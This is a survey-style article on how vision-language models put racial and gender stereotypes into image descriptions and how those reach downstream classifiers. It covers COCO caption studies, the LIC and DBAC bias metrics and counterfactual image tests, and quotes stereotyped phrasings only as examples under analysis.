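# Stereotypes in AI descriptions of people in images, and how they reach the classifiers that read them

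## How a description of a person becomes evidence for another model

A vision-language model is an AI model that takes images and text as input. Most of these models produce text. A user can upload a photograph, type a request such as "describe this image", and get back anything from a one-line caption to several paragraphs. People first used these descriptions directly, to search a photo album or to learn from a screen reader what a picture on a web page shows. Now a second program often uses the description to decide something, such as whether a meme is hateful, whether a person on a security camera is a threat, or what a new model should learn. If the description contains a stereotype about the person in the picture, the second program treats it like any other observation in the description.

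### From picture to text

*Measuring Representational Harms in Image Captioning* (Wang, Barocas and colleagues, 2022) describes the classic design of a captioning system, which has two parts. A computer vision model turns the picture into visual features (lists of numbers) and sometimes into labels for the things it detects. A language model then writes the caption one word at a time, and each word depends on the features and on all the words before it. Newer models combine the two parts and train them together, but they also write in sequence.

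A stereotype can enter through either the vision model or the language model. The vision model might pick out a football only when it is beside a masculine-looking person. The language model might write "A woman" and then continue with whatever usually followed those words in its training text, even if nothing in the picture supports it.

Every description also leaves things out. A caption for a photograph of a kitchen may mention only the wooden cabinets and the black appliances. The wording of the request affects what is included, so "write a very short caption" and "describe this image in detail" produce different selections from the same picture. Leaving things out becomes a bias only when the selection depends on who is in the picture.

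### Why a second model gets the text

One reason developers have one model describe images for another is to save money. A company that already runs a strong text-only language model can attach a small vision-language model to it instead of training a large one. *Be My Eyes* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses a small model to describe the image and a large text-only model to reason about the description. Only the small model needs training, and an engineer can replace either one without changing the other. Phones and other small devices may not have enough memory for a large combined model, as *Latent-Lens* (Shahdloo, Sardari and Salvaris, 2026) points out, so developers pair two small ones.

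Text is also convenient to handle. *CaptionQA* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) lists systems that use captions in place of images for search, shopping recommendations and robots' long-term memory. Some designers prefer captions because a written index exposes less than the private photographs it describes. Many existing tools accept only text. The system in *Prompting for Multimodal Hateful Meme Classification* (2023), for instance, converts the meme's picture into a caption so that a text-only language model can classify it.

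Descriptions also make flags easier to explain, because a moderator can read the sentence that led to a flag, unlike the numbers inside an image model, which nobody can read. But a fluent sentence looks like a reason even when the picture doesn't support it.

### What the second model cannot recover

A model describes an image, and a downstream classifier assigns a label based on that description. The classifier can be a second model or a second step of the same model. Yang and colleagues write the last step as A = LLM(Q, C), where a text-only language model produces an answer A from a question Q and a caption C, without the image as input.

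Suppose two quite different photographs both yield the caption "A person playing tennis". The classifier receives the same input twice, so nothing in its behaviour can depend on how the photographs differ. Information theory has a general rule for this. Write X for the image, D for the description and L for the label. If L depends on X only through D, then

I(X; L) ≤ I(X; D),

where I, the mutual information, measures how far knowledge of one quantity narrows down the other. A better classifier can make better use of the description, but it cannot put back what the description lacks.

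The details that captions leave out are often mundane. *RAVEN* (2026), a paper on memory for robots, describes a captioner that reduces a pack of chicken thighs to "meat in a refrigerator", after which a search for chicken thighs can fail. In an example from *Read Before You Use* (2026), the captions omit that some dates on a whiteboard have been crossed out, the detail needed to answer a later question. In descriptions of people, the missing detail may be a uniform or a set of car keys. A language model can fill such a gap with a guess, but the guess comes from its training text rather than the photograph, so it can introduce a second stereotype.

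Additions are harder to deal with than omissions, because the classifier can't check a phrase like "he looks nervous" against the picture. Yang and colleagues build this difference into their scoring. A caption scores 1 when it leads the text-only model to the right answer, 0 when it leads to a wrong one, and 1/K + 0.05 when the model picks "cannot answer from the caption", where K is the number of substantive options. With four options that is 0.30, so a caption that omits the needed detail scores higher than one that misleads the model.

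This argument applies only to systems in which the second model receives nothing but a fixed text. In *Be My Eyes*, the text-only model can send follow-up questions to get details missing from the first description. This works only if the questions target the missing details, and the replies come from the same vision-language model, whose responses Huang and colleagues call the "sole communication channel". Other classifiers receive both the image and the text and could in principle compare them, but experiments are needed to show whether they do. Shahdloo and colleagues drop the text and pass the first model's internal numerical states to the second, which preserves more visual detail but leaves no sentence for a person to inspect.

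A biased description does not guarantee a biased decision, so measuring bias in the description alone does not show whether it affects the decision. Bias propagates when it passes from one model's output or internal representation into another model's output, and researchers disagree about how reliably this happens. *Survey of Social Bias in Vision-Language Models* (Lee, Bang and colleagues, 2023) reports that some researchers argue that bias inside a model often never reaches the task the model is used for, while others reply that nobody can rule this out in such opaque systems.

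### Four ways a description carries a stereotype

A stereotype is a generalised belief about a social group that a person or model applies to someone because of their perceived membership in that group. Perceived membership may differ from the person's identity, because an annotator or model assigns race, gender or age based on the skin, hair and clothes visible in a photograph.

Beukeboom and Burgers (2019), in *How Stereotypes Are Shared Through Language*, review how people talk about one another. They separate the labels speakers give people from the way they describe behaviour, and within each they separate content from wording. Models learn from human text, and their descriptions can differ in the same ways. In an invented photograph, a man walks out of a shop at dusk with a cardboard box under one arm and a receipt in his hand.

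A description may include a group label that nobody asked for. For example, a model may write "A Black man leaves a shop with a box" but only "A man leaves a shop with a box" when the man looks white. Even if the label is accurate, using it for only one group treats the other as the default, as "female surgeon" and "male nurse" do. The downstream classifier can also apply its own associations to the label. Some tasks do need the label. *Pro-Cap* (2023), a hateful-meme detection system, deliberately prompts a vision-language model for race and gender.

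An unsupported inference goes beyond what the picture shows, as in "A shoplifter leaves a shop with a box." *Stereotyping and Bias in the Flickr30K Dataset* (van Miltenburg, 2016) sorts such inferences in human-written captions into six categories: activity, ethnicity, event, goal, relation, and status or occupation. Danger is not a category, but a guessed goal such as "looking for something to steal" implies much the same. Ethnicity is included because a photograph cannot establish that a dark-skinned person is, for example, African-American.

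Selective mention can convey a stereotype without any false word. For example, a model describes the man in the photograph as "A man leaves a shop with a box", but describes a man of another perceived group, in the same pose, as leaving "with a box and a receipt". In *Taxonomizing and Measuring Representational Harms*, Katzman, Wang and colleagues (2023) argue that a system that tags men with their professions and women with their looks perpetuates a stereotype even if every tag is correct. They also show why deleting all group words isn't a neutral solution. If a photograph of suffragists on a march is tagged only "people", "walking" and "street", the tags omit the reason for the march.

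Finally, the tone or level of detail can differ between groups. For example, one description might say that a man "strolls out of a shop with a box" and another that a man "slips out of a shop, clutching a box". Beukeboom and Burgers describe subtler differences. Abstract wording ("he is aggressive") presents behavior as a lasting trait, while concrete wording ("he pushes the door") describes a single action. A negation such as "the garbage man was not stupid" implies that one would expect a garbage man to be stupid.

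A reader who has the photograph can spot the bias in the word "shoplifter" at once. Bias is harder to spot when a description adds a label nobody asked for, leaves out a receipt, or uses a verb that suggests stealth. Each of these choices may seem fair for a single picture, and the bias appears only when someone compares many descriptions across groups. A downstream classifier usually reads one description at a time, so it can't make that comparison.

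### Mentions and ordinary mistakes

Text can contain a stereotype without endorsing it. Philosophers distinguish using a word from mentioning it. "Bananas have a peel" uses the word "bananas", while "'bananas' has seven letters" mentions it. *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech* (Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) applies this distinction to online hate. "Jews are born greedy" states a stereotype. A reply that traces the charge of greed to medieval prejudice mentions the stereotype to reject it, but contains most of the same alarming words. People writing informally often leave out the quotation marks that would signal a mention.

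The distinction between mentioning a stereotype and stating it as fact matters most for interpretations, which are generated text about what an image or meme implies beyond what is visible. An interpretation of a sexist driving joke has to refer to the stereotype. "The meme relies on the stereotype that women drive badly" mentions it, whereas "The meme is about how badly women drive" states it as fact. A word filter would treat the two sentences almost identically, but only the first is a sound basis for judging the meme.

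An ordinary recognition error, such as mistaking an umbrella for a walking stick, need not involve any belief about a group. In *Measuring machine learning harms from stereotypes*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2024) divide errors into those that reinforce a stereotype, those that violate one and those that are neutral. If a system detects an oven where there is none, the error reinforces a stereotype if the photograph shows a woman and violates one if it shows a man. They object to treating every statistical difference between groups as a stereotype, since many associations between objects and groups don't correspond to any belief that people hold.

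Accuracy and stereotyping are therefore separate questions. A model that mistakes phones for guns equally often for all groups is dangerous, but its errors don't suggest a stereotype about any of them. If it makes the mistake more often with Black men, it reinforces a stereotype about them. The description with the missing receipt would pass a check for false statements.

### How the decision goes wrong

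Fairness researchers distinguish representational harm from allocational harm. A portrayal causes representational harm when it casts a group in a worse light, even if nobody acts on it. A decision causes allocational harm when it unfairly deprives people of an opportunity or a resource. Katzman and colleagues regard computer vision as less prone to allocational harm because such systems do not typically hand out jobs or loans. This reasoning is weaker once a downstream classifier takes the description as input, because the portrayal then becomes grounds for removing someone's post or sending a guard after them.

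A classifier can mistake a harmless image for a harmful one, or miss a harmful one. Loaded words in the description can cause the first error. A description in which the man with the receipt "slips out of a shop, clutching a box" can lead a classifier to flag the image for suspicious behaviour. A classifier can also label a meme that criticises racism as harmful if the interpretation it reads is full of the words the meme criticises.

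Conversely, a hateful message restated as plain fact can look harmless. "The meme is about how badly women drive" sounds calm and informative and contains no insult. Memes are especially open to this because, as *Detecting and Mitigating Hateful Content in Multimodal Memes with Vision-Language Models* (2025) explains, the picture and the text may each be innocent alone and hateful only in combination. For example, a meme might put the words "Pest control is on its way" over a photograph of an immigrant family at a bus stop. A description that reports a family at a bus stop, and then a notice about pest control, is accurate about both but omits the implication that the family are pests.

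A single accuracy figure can hide both errors. Fairness researchers use a stricter criterion, equality of odds, which compares error rates between groups. Write T for the correct label and G for the perceived group; then for any two groups a and b the criterion requires

Pr(L = harmful | T = t, G = a) = Pr(L = harmful | T = t, G = b),

both when t is "harmless" and when t is "harmful". Suppose a classifier handles 100 harmless and 100 harmful images for each of two groups. For one group it wrongly flags 20 of the harmless images and catches every harmful one. For the other it flags no harmless image and misses 20 harmful ones. Accuracy is 90 per cent for both, but members of one group face false suspicion and members of the other go unprotected.

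## Race and gender in the captions of models trained on COCO

Captioning models learn to describe pictures by imitating captions that paid online workers wrote for photographs. Much of the research on bias uses Flickr30K, a collection of over 30,000 photographs, and COCO (Common Objects in Context), which is larger. Both have five captions per photograph. A model can learn any stereotypes those captions contain.

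### Stereotypes in the human captions

Flickr30K was built on the assumption that its captions contain only what a viewer can see. In one photograph that van Miltenburg discusses, a blond woman and a bald man stand indoors and look at each other. One of the five captions describes only that. Another reads "A worker is being scolded by her boss in a stern lecture", and a third describes a "hot, blond girl" whose boss is criticising her. Both make the man the boss, though nothing in the photograph shows that either person employs the other. Van Miltenburg calls such inferences unwarranted.

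Other biases become visible only when captions are counted. Van Miltenburg sorted 697 photographs whose captions contain the word "baby" and found 504 white babies, 66 Asian and 36 Black. (Most of the rest showed no baby.) Caption writers mentioned race in 5 of the photographs of white babies (about 1 per cent), 3 of those of Asian babies (5 per cent) and 4 of those of Black babies (11 per cent). These numbers are too small to conclude much about the difference between Asian and Black babies, but writers clearly treated white as the default and usually didn't mention it.

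*Cross-linguistic differences and similarities in image descriptions* (2017) found unwarranted inferences throughout Dutch and German captions for the same kind of photographs too. Writers often assumed that a woman with an infant was the mother, and for one picture, writers in English, Dutch and German all suggested that a woman was the grandmother. One German writer described two airline stewards in trouser suits as well-dressed lesbians. Having five captions per picture may dilute the effect of one odd caption, but it doesn't help when most writers make the same guess.

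Van Miltenburg doubted that a program could find such phrases reliably. Wang and colleagues later tried to do it using word lists. Their program flags a caption that names something a photograph can't establish, such as an occupation, a mood or a family relation. This check would catch "boss". The program also flags a caption that is more specific than the labels people gave the same image. This second check treats the human labels as correct, so it can't find a stereotype that the labels already contain.

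### Skin tone in COCO

COCO came without labels for race, so Zhao, Wang and Russakovsky (2021) collected them for *Understanding and Evaluating Racial Biases in Image Captioning*. They selected 28,315 people who appear large enough in 15,762 COCO photographs and showed each one to three online workers. The workers rated skin colour on the six-step Fitzpatrick scale from dermatology and marked the person as male, female or unsure. The researchers took the majority answer and grouped steps 1 to 3 as lighter and 4 to 6 as darker. The labels record how workers perceived each person, and they use skin colour as a proxy for race.

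Workers judged 61 per cent of the people in the collection to be lighter-skinned and 8 per cent to be darker-skinned. They were unsure or disagreed about the rest. Men outnumbered women two to one. Only 226 photographs (1.4 per cent) had a darker-skinned woman as the main figure.

COCO's caption writers treated white as the default too. Zhao and colleagues estimate that writers used a racial word for 0.54 per cent of people who looked Black, eighteen times the rate for people who looked white (0.03 per cent). About a quarter of the captions that called someone white also mentioned a person of another race, as in "the white woman and Black woman". The captions also contained slurs.

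Zhao and colleagues then trained six captioners on COCO, three of an older design and three built on the transformer, the architecture behind today's language models. Only one of the six, a model named Transformer, used racial or cultural descriptors. It used them in only 14 captions in a test on about 11,000 photographs, but 10 of these are clear cases of the model adding ethnicity on its own, because no human caption for those photographs contained any such word. Its caption for a photograph of a crowded farmers' market with a line of cars outside mentioned "a mexican restaurant".

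It is less clear why the other five avoided such words. Rarity is only part of the reason. "Japanese" occurs 69 times in the training captions and never in the output of AoANet, one of the newer captioners, while "soaked" occurs 61 times in training and 6 times in generated captions.

Differences in wording are harder to attribute to the caption writer, because photographs of darker-skinned people in COCO more often show streets and vehicles, while those of lighter-skinned people more often show rooms and furniture. To control for this, Zhao and colleagues blanked out the people, paired each photograph of a darker-skinned person with the most similar scene from the lighter-skinned group, and kept the closest 40 per cent of pairs, 876 photographs in all. A classifier given only these scenes could not distinguish the two groups.

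A classifier could partly tell from the captions whether they described lighter- or darker-skinned people. Its performance was measured by AUC, the chance that it correctly ranks a pair of captions, one from each group; guessing would score 50 per cent. On human captions, it scored 68.9 per cent using a numerical summary of each caption's meaning, and 61.8 per cent using a list of which common words the caption contained, with racial words removed. The human captions of lighter-skinned people were also slightly more positive in tone. In the models' captions, the difference in meaning nearly vanished (52 to 56 per cent), but the difference in word choice remained (63 to 68 per cent). Much of the difference in word choice looks harmless; for example, AoANet tended to use "road" for darker-skinned people and "street" for lighter-skinned people in similar scenes.

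There is little evidence for Zhao and colleagues' warning that bias seems to grow as captioners improve. On word choice, FC, the simplest of the six captioners, scored 65.9, almost the same as Transformer at 66.0. Oscar, a newer model trained on more data, scored 64.4.

### Guessing gender from a caption with the gender removed

By 2022 researchers had several ways to score gender bias in captions. *Surveying the Landscape of Image Captioning Evaluation* (2024) describes three. One counts wrong gender words, another compares the number of male and female captions, and the third checks whether pairs such as "female" and "cooking" appear together more often in a model's captions than in human ones. The third measures bias amplification, a stronger link between a group and some content in a model's output than in its training data. All three scores depend only on chosen words in a caption.

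*Quantifying Societal Bias Amplification in Image Captioning* (Hirota, Nakashima and Garcia, 2022) proposed a score for the whole caption, called LIC (Leakage for Image Captioning). Leakage is how well a classifier can guess the perceived group from a description after the explicit group words are masked. If "woman" is masked in "a woman in a white dress holding an umbrella", most readers could still guess the gender. LIC turns leakage into a number in five steps.

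1. Take photographs with gender labels, half of women and half of men, and collect the model's captions and the human captions for them.
2. Replace every gender word with the same neutral marker.
3. In the human captions, also replace every word that the model never uses. People have a larger vocabulary, and the comparison should not turn on that.
4. Train one classifier to guess gender from the model's captions and another to guess it from the human captions.
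5. Score each caption in a test set. A correct guess earns the classifier's confidence in it, between 0.5 and 1, and a wrong guess earns 0. Average the scores and multiply by 100.

In symbols, for N captions from the model,

LIC_M = (100/N) × Σ sᵢ × 1[guess i is correct],

where sᵢ is the confidence and the bracket counts 1 for a correct guess and 0 for a wrong one. LIC_D is the same average for the human captions, and the final score is LIC = LIC_M − LIC_D. A positive score means that the model's captions give gender away more than the human ones do.

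If there are two groups and the captions contain no clue to which one a person belongs to, the classifier is right half the time, and its confidence should be 0.5 each time. An unbiased set of captions therefore has an average score of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, or 25 after multiplying by 100. This assumes that the classifier's confidence matches its accuracy. A classifier that guesses at random but reports 90 per cent confidence scores 45, which would look like heavy bias.

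Here is an invented example with four photographs.

| Person in the photograph | Guess from the model's caption | Score | Guess from the human caption | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Woman with an umbrella | woman, 0.9 | 0.9 | woman, 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Man on a skateboard | man, 0.8 | 0.8 | man, 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Man in a kitchen | woman, 0.7 | 0 | woman, 0.6 | 0 |
| Woman on a bench | woman, 0.6 | 0.6 | man, 0.6 | 0 |

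The model's captions score (0.9 + 0.8 + 0 + 0.6)/4 = 0.575, or 57.5. The human captions score (0.7 + 0.7)/4 = 0.35, or 35. LIC is the difference, 22.5. The man in the kitchen adds 0 to the model's score, even though the wrong guess about his gender rests on a stereotype, because LIC measures only whether captions reveal the correct gender.

Accurate captions can also leak gender, for example when the women in a set of photographs carry more umbrellas than the men. LIC subtracts the human score to allow for this, but a model that mentions every umbrella, where people mention only some, can still get a positive LIC without writing anything false.

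Hirota and colleagues tested nine captioners on COCO, using labels collected by Zhao and colleagues. For gender, the human captions scored about 39, well above 25, and all nine models scored higher, with a LIC between 3.7 and 11.8. For race, LIC ranged from 4.5 to 8.6. The models' captions revealed less about race than about gender overall, with an average LIC_M of 33.7 against 47.0. Models that matched human captions more closely tended to leak more, but the relationship was weak. Researchers have since used LIC to test longer generated captions, which scored worse.

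The model with the highest gender LIC score was trained with Equalizer, a method designed to reduce gender bias. Equalizer pushes a captioner to choose "man" or "woman" from the part of the image that shows the person, not from a nearby snowboard or stove. Compared with the same captioner without it, Equalizer lowered the score for wrong gender words from 12.9 to 7.7 but raised LIC from 7.2 to 11.8, an increase that checking only the gender words would have missed. Hirota and colleagues suggest that once the model had settled on a gender, it mentioned things that usually accompany that gender, whether or not they were in the picture.

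They also asked whether the bias comes from the picture or from the language side of the model. For Oscar, LIC_M was 48.5 on the original photographs. It fell to 46.2 when they masked the object most tied to gender, to 39.7 when they masked the person, and to 39.0 when they masked both. They conclude that the language model produces much of the bias that remains after masking. That may be right, but the rest of the scene is still visible, and later research has found gender cues in masked images.

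### Objections to LIC, and a score with a direction

LIC depends on the sentence encoder, the program that turns each caption into numbers for the classifier. Hirota and colleagues used an LSTM, a small network that they trained from scratch, for their main results. Among the captioning models, NIC had the lowest gender score and Equalizer the highest with every encoder. But NIC's LIC fell from 3.7 with the LSTM to −0.8 with a fine-tuned version of BERT, a larger pre-trained language model, so the finding that every model amplifies gender bias does not hold with every encoder.

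In *A Woman with a Knife or A Knife with a Woman?*, Nair, Tokas and Kerner (2025) supported this objection with results from more encoders. They trained six from scratch, and LIC for Oscar was positive with two and negative with four.

Their other objection is that LIC does not show the direction of the bias. Suppose a model writes "a woman is holding a knife" more often than it should. It may over-predict knives when a woman is present, or over-predict women when a knife is present. LIC gives one number for both, but a developer needs more training photographs of women with other objects to fix the first problem, and more of men with knives to fix the second.

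Their replacement is DBAC (Directional Bias Amplification in Captioning). To measure how far gender affects which objects a caption mentions, they mask the gender words, train a classifier to recover the gender, and compute for each set of captions

ω = Q × P(t) / P(a).

Q is how well the classifier does, P(t) is how often the object word t appears in the captions, and P(a) is how common gender a is in the photographs. The two probabilities come from Bayes' theorem, which turns "how likely is a woman, given this caption?" into "how likely is this caption, given a woman?" Nobody can state the probability of a whole sentence, so Nair and colleagues put the probability of the object word in its place. They acknowledge that the score may be off if other words carry bias too. The final score compares the model's captions (M) with the human ones (H):

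DBAC = (ω_M − ω_H) / (ω_M + ω_H + ε),

where ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. With ω_M = 0.6 and ω_H = 0.4, DBAC is about 0.2, or 20 on the scale they report. The score runs from −100 to 100, and a positive value means amplification. For the opposite direction, from objects to gender, they mask the object words instead.

DBAC also differs from LIC in how it handles words in the human captions that the model never uses. LIC replaces them all with one placeholder, so "changing a tire" and "changing a diaper" can become the same phrase. Nair and colleagues instead substitute the nearest word that the model does use, such as "wheel" for "tire", which keeps the clue to gender. This substitution raised the measured bias of the human captions by about 3 to 6 per cent on average.

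To test whether DBAC and LIC detect the effect of objects on gender, BLIP, a captioning model, was given versions of COCO photographs in which the people were progressively hidden. With less of each person visible, BLIP had to infer gender from the surroundings, so a good measure of this effect should rise. DBAC rose from 10 to 33, while LIC stayed between 9 and 11 for the first three versions and fell to about 0 for the last. LIC was not designed to separate this effect from that of gender on objects, so the result shows a gap in what it measures rather than an error.

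All 13 captioners tested showed a weaker link from gender to objects than the human captions did, and eight showed a stronger link from objects to gender. On this measure, the main fault of COCO captioners is inferring gender from the scene. The paper's main results and appendix give opposite signs for BLIP and Att2in, but the count is eight either way. Equalizer had a gender-to-object score of −9, against −44 for NIC, the older captioner it builds on. This is consistent with the suspicion that Equalizer ties more objects to gender, but Equalizer also had extra training data, which may explain part of the gap.

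Nair and colleagues' own figures don't support their claim that users of DBAC can choose any sentence encoder. Within a family of encoders, DBAC's gender scores vary less than LIC's, by an average of 84 per cent for encoders trained from scratch and 70 per cent for pre-trained ones. Between the two families, however, the sign of the score changes for six of the 13 captioners. LLaVA, a widely used open vision-language model, scores as reducing bias with all six encoders trained from scratch and as increasing it with all four pre-trained ones. A single score is therefore weak evidence that a captioner amplifies bias, and a comparison between two captioners is more reliable if it holds across several encoders.

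### What newer models write

Newer vision-language models have replaced the COCO captioners of 2021 and 2022. They learn from far more data, and developers train many of them to avoid statements about a person's race or gender. In recent studies, researchers have mostly tested whether these models name a gender at all, and whether they name the right one.

Marin-Llobet, Henniger and Banaji (2026), in *Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input*, generated pictures of workers whose faces and bodies gave no sign of gender, 60 for each of 15 occupations. They asked four small open models to describe what the person was doing. Two Qwen models and InternVL wrote "the person" almost every time. The fourth model, LLaVA, called 80 per cent of the delivery drivers and 57 per cent of the cleaners men, although most cleaners in the United States are women.

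The models stopped using neutral wording when the researchers asked them to guess gender. All four called between 88 and 97 per cent of the hairdressers male, although 92 per cent of people in the occupation are female. The usual stereotype would predict the opposite, so the fault here is a male default that overrides the stereotype. Measurements inside the models support this, as associations with women were often present in the middle layers but faded before the output.

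LLaVA also assigns a gender to people in photographs when their gender is unclear. *BioPro* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) shows an earlier version describing a skateboarder as "a young man" when annotators had marked the gender as unsure.

Open accusations seem to be rare in newer captions. In *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) used InternVL3 to describe the people detected in a collection of some 400 million web images, and found few crime-related words and a mostly positive tone. Groups can still differ even when the overall rate is low. Using the word "person" doesn't solve the problem either, because the other things a caption mentions can reveal gender, which is why LIC exists.

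Newer models also have a source of bias that the COCO captioners lacked, which is the examples in the prompt. A user can include a few captioned images, and the model imitates them without further training (in-context learning). Xiang, Nakashima and Garcia (2026) tested how the people in those examples affect six open models in *Gender Bias in Vision-Language In-Context Learning*. They used 2,130 COCO photographs, half of men and half of women. They counted a caption as wrong if it named the wrong gender or both genders, and as correct if it had no gender word. Their bias score is the error rate for men minus the error rate for women, so a negative score means the model does worse on women.

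Without examples, the models' gender gaps were small, between −1.7 and +0.2 percentage points. Examples pushed most of the models towards the gender shown. The gap for Phi-3.5-vision, a small Microsoft model, moved from −0.1 to −1.9 after eight examples of men, and to +2.1 after eight examples of women. The examples made the model less accurate on the gender they didn't show. Its error rate on women was 2.3 per cent after the male examples and 0.8 per cent after the female ones.

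These shifts are small, but they became very large when Xiang and colleagues had the models complete phrases such as "the doctor and" with either "his" or "her". In a caption, the models could avoid that choice by writing "person". With eight male examples, Qwen-VL chose the wrong pronoun for 86 per cent of women, compared with 10 per cent with female examples. The examples made little difference when the models answered questions about a picture, with gender words removed from the questions.

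Developers often pick examples automatically, by searching for the images or captions most similar to the new photograph. In COCO this mostly retrieves images of men, because the pool contains twice as many men as women. For Phi-3.5-vision, automatic selection gave gaps of −2.3 and −2.4, slightly worse than using only examples of men. A balanced pool helped only partly, since the closest matches could still be mostly of one gender.

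Standard scores of caption quality barely reflected this. The same model's CLIPScore, which measures how well a caption fits its image, was 32.0 with male examples and 31.7 with female ones, even though the gender gap reversed. Xiang and colleagues also replaced the example photographs with synthetic images made from the same captions. Among captions that named a gender, this reduced the gap for three of four models, by less than one percentage point. The captions in the examples had not changed, so some of the bias must have come from the photographs.

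## The same scene with a different person: tests with matched images

When a captioner writes differently about women and men in COCO, the difference may come partly from the surroundings in the photographs. Zhao and colleagues reduced this problem by pairing similar scenes, but the two photographs in a pair still showed different places.

Small changes to the surroundings in a photograph can change a bias score substantially. *Bias in Gender Bias Benchmarks* (2025) reports a test on four collections of photographs with gender labels. Masking a tenth of the objects, or slightly blurring the background, shifted the scores of text-writing models by up to 175 per cent, although neither change alters anyone's gender. That figure is a maximum, and a percentage change can easily be large when the original score is small. Still, a score from ordinary photographs may partly reflect the objects and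 background.

Counterfactual images match in everything except the perceived group of the person shown. If a model writes "doctor" for a man and "nurse" for a woman in the same scrubs and the same corridor, the surroundings can't explain the difference. Models choose words partly at random, so researchers repeat each request and look for differences that persist on average. But ordinary photographs don't come in matched pairs, so someone has to make the second image, and any accidental difference between the two will look like an effect of race or gender.

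### Fifty everyday scenes

Fraser and Kiritchenko (2024), in *Examining Gender and Racial Bias in Large Vision-Language Models*, used the image generator Midjourney to make four versions of 50 scenes, one each with a Black man, a Black woman, a white man and a white woman. They checked the versions by hand and named the collection PAIRS. In 20 scenes the person's job is ambiguous. Another 20 show daily activities such as cooking or riding a bus. The remaining 10 can be read as innocent or criminal. For example, a person opening a window may be the homeowner or a burglar.

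They tested four open models from 2023 (LLaVA, mPLUG-Owl, InstructBLIP and miniGPT-4), first with a forced choice, such as whether a person in scrubs was a doctor or a nurse. An answer scored 1 if it named the male-dominated job, −1 if it named the female-dominated job, and 0 otherwise, including for a refusal. Three runs per image gave 120 answers about men and 120 about women for each model. A model passes this test if its average score is the same for both genders, even if it favours one job overall. All four models had a higher average for men, and each difference was statistically significant. The models tended to call a man in a headset a system administrator and a woman in a headset a receptionist.

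The results for race were less consistent. Fraser and Kiritchenko used the images of daily activities to ask about status, for example whether the person was wealthy or poor. Three models rated white people as higher status on average, two of them significantly. On the crime scenes, no model differed significantly between Black and white people. But with only 20 images of each race, the test could have missed a modest difference.

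The same ten crime scenes gave a different result when the models could write freely. Six prompts asked for a description, a story, a character's backstory and similar texts. Fraser and Kiritchenko then looked for words that appeared unusually often for one group, using a score based on pointwise mutual information. For a word w and a group g, this is

PMI(w, g) = log [P(w | g) / P(w)],

which is zero when the word is as common for that group as for everyone, and positive when it is more common.

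They found clear bias against Black men or Black women in three of the ten scenes. When the person wore an orange prison jumpsuit, all four models connected the Black man with crime or prison, and none connected the white woman with either. In mPLUG-Owl's text, the suit makes her feel like "a hard worker and professional". Three models also linked the white man to crime, so gender accounts for a good part of this contrast. In a courtroom scene, some models described the Black man or the Black woman as a criminal, and none described the white people that way. mPLUG-Owl also invented a gun in pictures of Black people with a baseball bat or a ski mask, but miniGPT-4 described only the white man in the ski mask as a criminal.

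This part of the evidence consists of word lists and examples, without significance tests. The analysis also pooled the text from all six prompts, so it can't show how much of the talk of crime came from plain descriptions and how much from invented backstories. The difference matters because a downstream classifier is far more likely to read a description than a backstory.

### Fifty-seven million answers

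Howard, Fraser and colleagues (2024), in *Uncovering Bias in Large Vision-Language Models at Scale with Counterfactuals*, kept the prompts apart and used many more images. Their 171,000 pictures, made with the image generator Stable Diffusion, show people at work in a wide range of occupations. The pictures come in matched sets of three kinds:

- 7,936 sets of 12 images vary race (six groups) and gender.
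- 5,052 sets of 10 vary gender and one physical trait: skinny, obese, young, old or tattooed.
- 836 sets of 30 vary race and the same traits.

Five open models answered each prompt three times per image. With extra prompts and follow-up tests, this produced over 57 million texts. The main prompts included one asking for a detailed description of the image ("Describe") and one asking for five keywords on the person's characteristics ("Characteristics"). None of the main prompts mentioned race, gender or build.

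Nobody can read 57 million texts, so Howard and colleagues used Perspective, an automatic classifier that gives a text a toxicity score t between 0 and 1. For each matched set c they computed

MaxToxicity(c) = max t − min t,

where the maximum and minimum run over all images in the set. If the texts about twelve versions of a plumber score between 0.04 and 0.31, MaxToxicity is 0.27. The table gives the range across the five open models. The 90th percentile is the value that one set in ten exceeds.

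| What varies in the set | Describe: mean | Describe: 90th percentile | Characteristics: mean | Characteristics: 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race and gender | 0.05–0.08 | 0.09–0.13 | 0.10–0.20 | 0.19–0.30 |
| Physical trait and gender | 0.05–0.07 | 0.08–0.10 | 0.14–0.23 | 0.30–0.42 |
| Physical trait and race | 0.07–0.12 | 0.12–0.19 | 0.19–0.31 | 0.34–0.47 |

Plain descriptions were rarely offensive about anyone. The gaps grew when the prompt asked for a judgement of the person, which suggests that the prompt's wording matters at least as much as the choice of model. Howard and colleagues also tested GPT-4o on a smaller sample. Its scores were mostly lower, partly because it refused some requests.

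Absolute MaxToxicity values are hard to interpret because the metric is the gap between the highest and lowest scores in a set. That gap is above zero even when the differences are random, and it tends to grow with the size of the set. Sets of 30 would therefore score higher than sets of 10 even if the models ignored race and build.

Some groups received the most toxic text more often than chance would predict. Among the sets with the largest gaps, Black men and women accounted for 40 to 50 per cent of the highest scores. They are two of twelve groups, so chance alone would give them about 17 per cent. Obese people accounted for 60 to 80 per cent, against 20 per cent by chance.

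Some of the excess for Black people may come from Perspective. In a sample of 50 texts, its verdicts agreed almost perfectly with those of three human readers, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.88 (1 is perfect agreement). In a second sample, in which every text described a Black person as Black, kappa was lower, at 0.72. Perspective is itself a classifier that reads generated text, and it reacted to the combination of a racial label and a weapon, flagging some harmless texts such as one about a Black policewoman with a holstered gun.

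Howard and colleagues also listed the words that each model used disproportionately for a group, and had GPT-4o pick out those that could reinforce a stereotype. These included "basketball", "rapper" and "jail" for Black men, "sassy" and "bossy" for Black women, "studious" for young Asians, and "lazy" and "unprofessional" for obese Latinos. PMI measures how unevenly a model uses a word across groups, not how often, and it tends to favour rare words. Most of the texts were neutral about race and gender.

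Other differences appear without any offensive words. Texts about old and obese people contained the fewest words for competence, on average as well as in extreme cases. LLaVA-7b's backstories for white women were three times as long as those for Indian women.

To find out where the pattern comes from, Howard and colleagues replaced each image with a sentence describing it, including the person's race, gender or build, and asked the language model behind each system for the same five keywords. MaxToxicity for the language models correlated with MaxToxicity for the full systems, with coefficients between 0.50 and 0.77. Much of the bias therefore seems to be present before a model is given a picture, though most of the full systems had larger gaps than their language models.

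### Direct questions and indirect tasks

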